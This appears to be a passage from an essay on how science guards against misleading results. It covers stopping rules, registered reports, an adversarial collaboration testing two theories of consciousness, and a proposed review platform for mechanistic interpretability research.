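Drug companies have used stopping rules for decades, but these can still mislead. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both main trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because a planned analysis of the early data gave them too small a chance of success. Seven months later, with data from more patients, it announced that one of the trials had succeeded. Statisticians still disagree about which conclusion was right.

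### Registered reports

The evidence is better for registered reports, which journals accept before the results are known. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 of them in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose this format for riskier ideas or for replications, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

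Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only two did. Part of the drop may be because treatments had become harder to improve.

Both arrangements reveal failures that would otherwise stay hidden, but they don't help if the whole field is testing the wrong thing. For example, suicide researchers could have registered every study in advance and still spent fifty years on the easier question.

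### Rivals who design a test together

In an *adversarial collaboration*, supporters of rival theories agree on an experiment and on what each result would mean. One such collaboration tested two theories of consciousness. *Global neuronal workspace theory* holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a large role in this. *Integrated information theory* holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a network influence one another as a whole. Its supporters expect to find consciousness mainly toward the back of the brain.

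Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported results from 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. Researchers recorded their brain activity with one of three techniques, including electrodes inside the skulls of 34 epilepsy patients. Supporters of the two theories had agreed in advance on what would count as passing or failing. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data, using a third of it to settle their methods and the rest for the final test.

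Each theory failed an important prediction:

- **Workspace theory** predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The researchers found the first but generally not the second. Weak equipment is an unlikely explanation, since they detected such responses elsewhere in the brain.
- **Integrated information theory** predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible. The researchers found only brief synchronisation, although they had few electrodes in one of the relevant areas.

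Integrated information theory passed its test on whether the back of the brain holds information for as long as a picture is shown, but information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second.

The consortium declined to name a winner and printed replies from both sides. Ferrante and colleagues had also warned that supporters could respond to bad results as Lakatos would have expected, by changing their claims about where in the brain consciousness arises while keeping the mathematical core of their theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace theorists have published their own reading of the data. After early results came out in 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, partly because they thought the experiments had not tested its central ideas.

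The collaboration produced results that both sides had agreed beforehand would count as failures, though it didn't settle the argument. Such agreement is unusual in a field where, as Ferrante and colleagues point out, support for a theory often depends on the choice of method. The process was also slow. The group, called the Cogitate Consortium, traces the project to a meeting in Seattle in March 2018, seven years before the main paper. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, about two years before the results. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, describe follow-up experiments in monkeys and mice, with a stopping rule based on Bayes factors and interpretations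 fixed in advance.

### Reviewing that continues after publication

Mechanistic interpretability has no arrangement on this scale. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third paper later found that both explanations were partly right, but that the methods behind them had made them impossible to compare.

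Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, failed experiments and criticisms too small for a paper. Members would turn repeated lessons into guidelines, such as testing every method on a random network or training several SAEs to see whether the same features reappear. Software would record which claims depend on which results and alert readers when a result fails. To attract reviewers, the platform would give them a public record of their contributions that they could show to employers.

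One of their examples shows why this might help. Someone used causal scrubbing to retest the 2022 explanation of how a small language model picks the right name, and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. The retest appeared in a forum comment, where many people who relied on the explanation would never have seen it.

Lan and colleagues also built a small tool in which a language model checks a written explanation against ten guidelines. A sample explanation met eight and failed two, including a guideline to repeat the analysis from different random starting points. The tool checks whether the text offers evidence on each point, not whether the evidence is sound, so researchers could learn to write explanations that pass. Lan and colleagues warn against treating such guidelines as a definitive checklist.

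They answer the objection that the field is too young for standards by making every guideline open to revision. They also reject the view that practical success is enough, because someone still has to define what it means for a method to "steer well". But they admit that the platform still lacks the active users it needs. Setting up a platform may not be enough, since weak baselines stayed common in document retrieval despite the public database that the 2009 auditors set up. A platform for interpretability would probably need conferences or funders to require its use.
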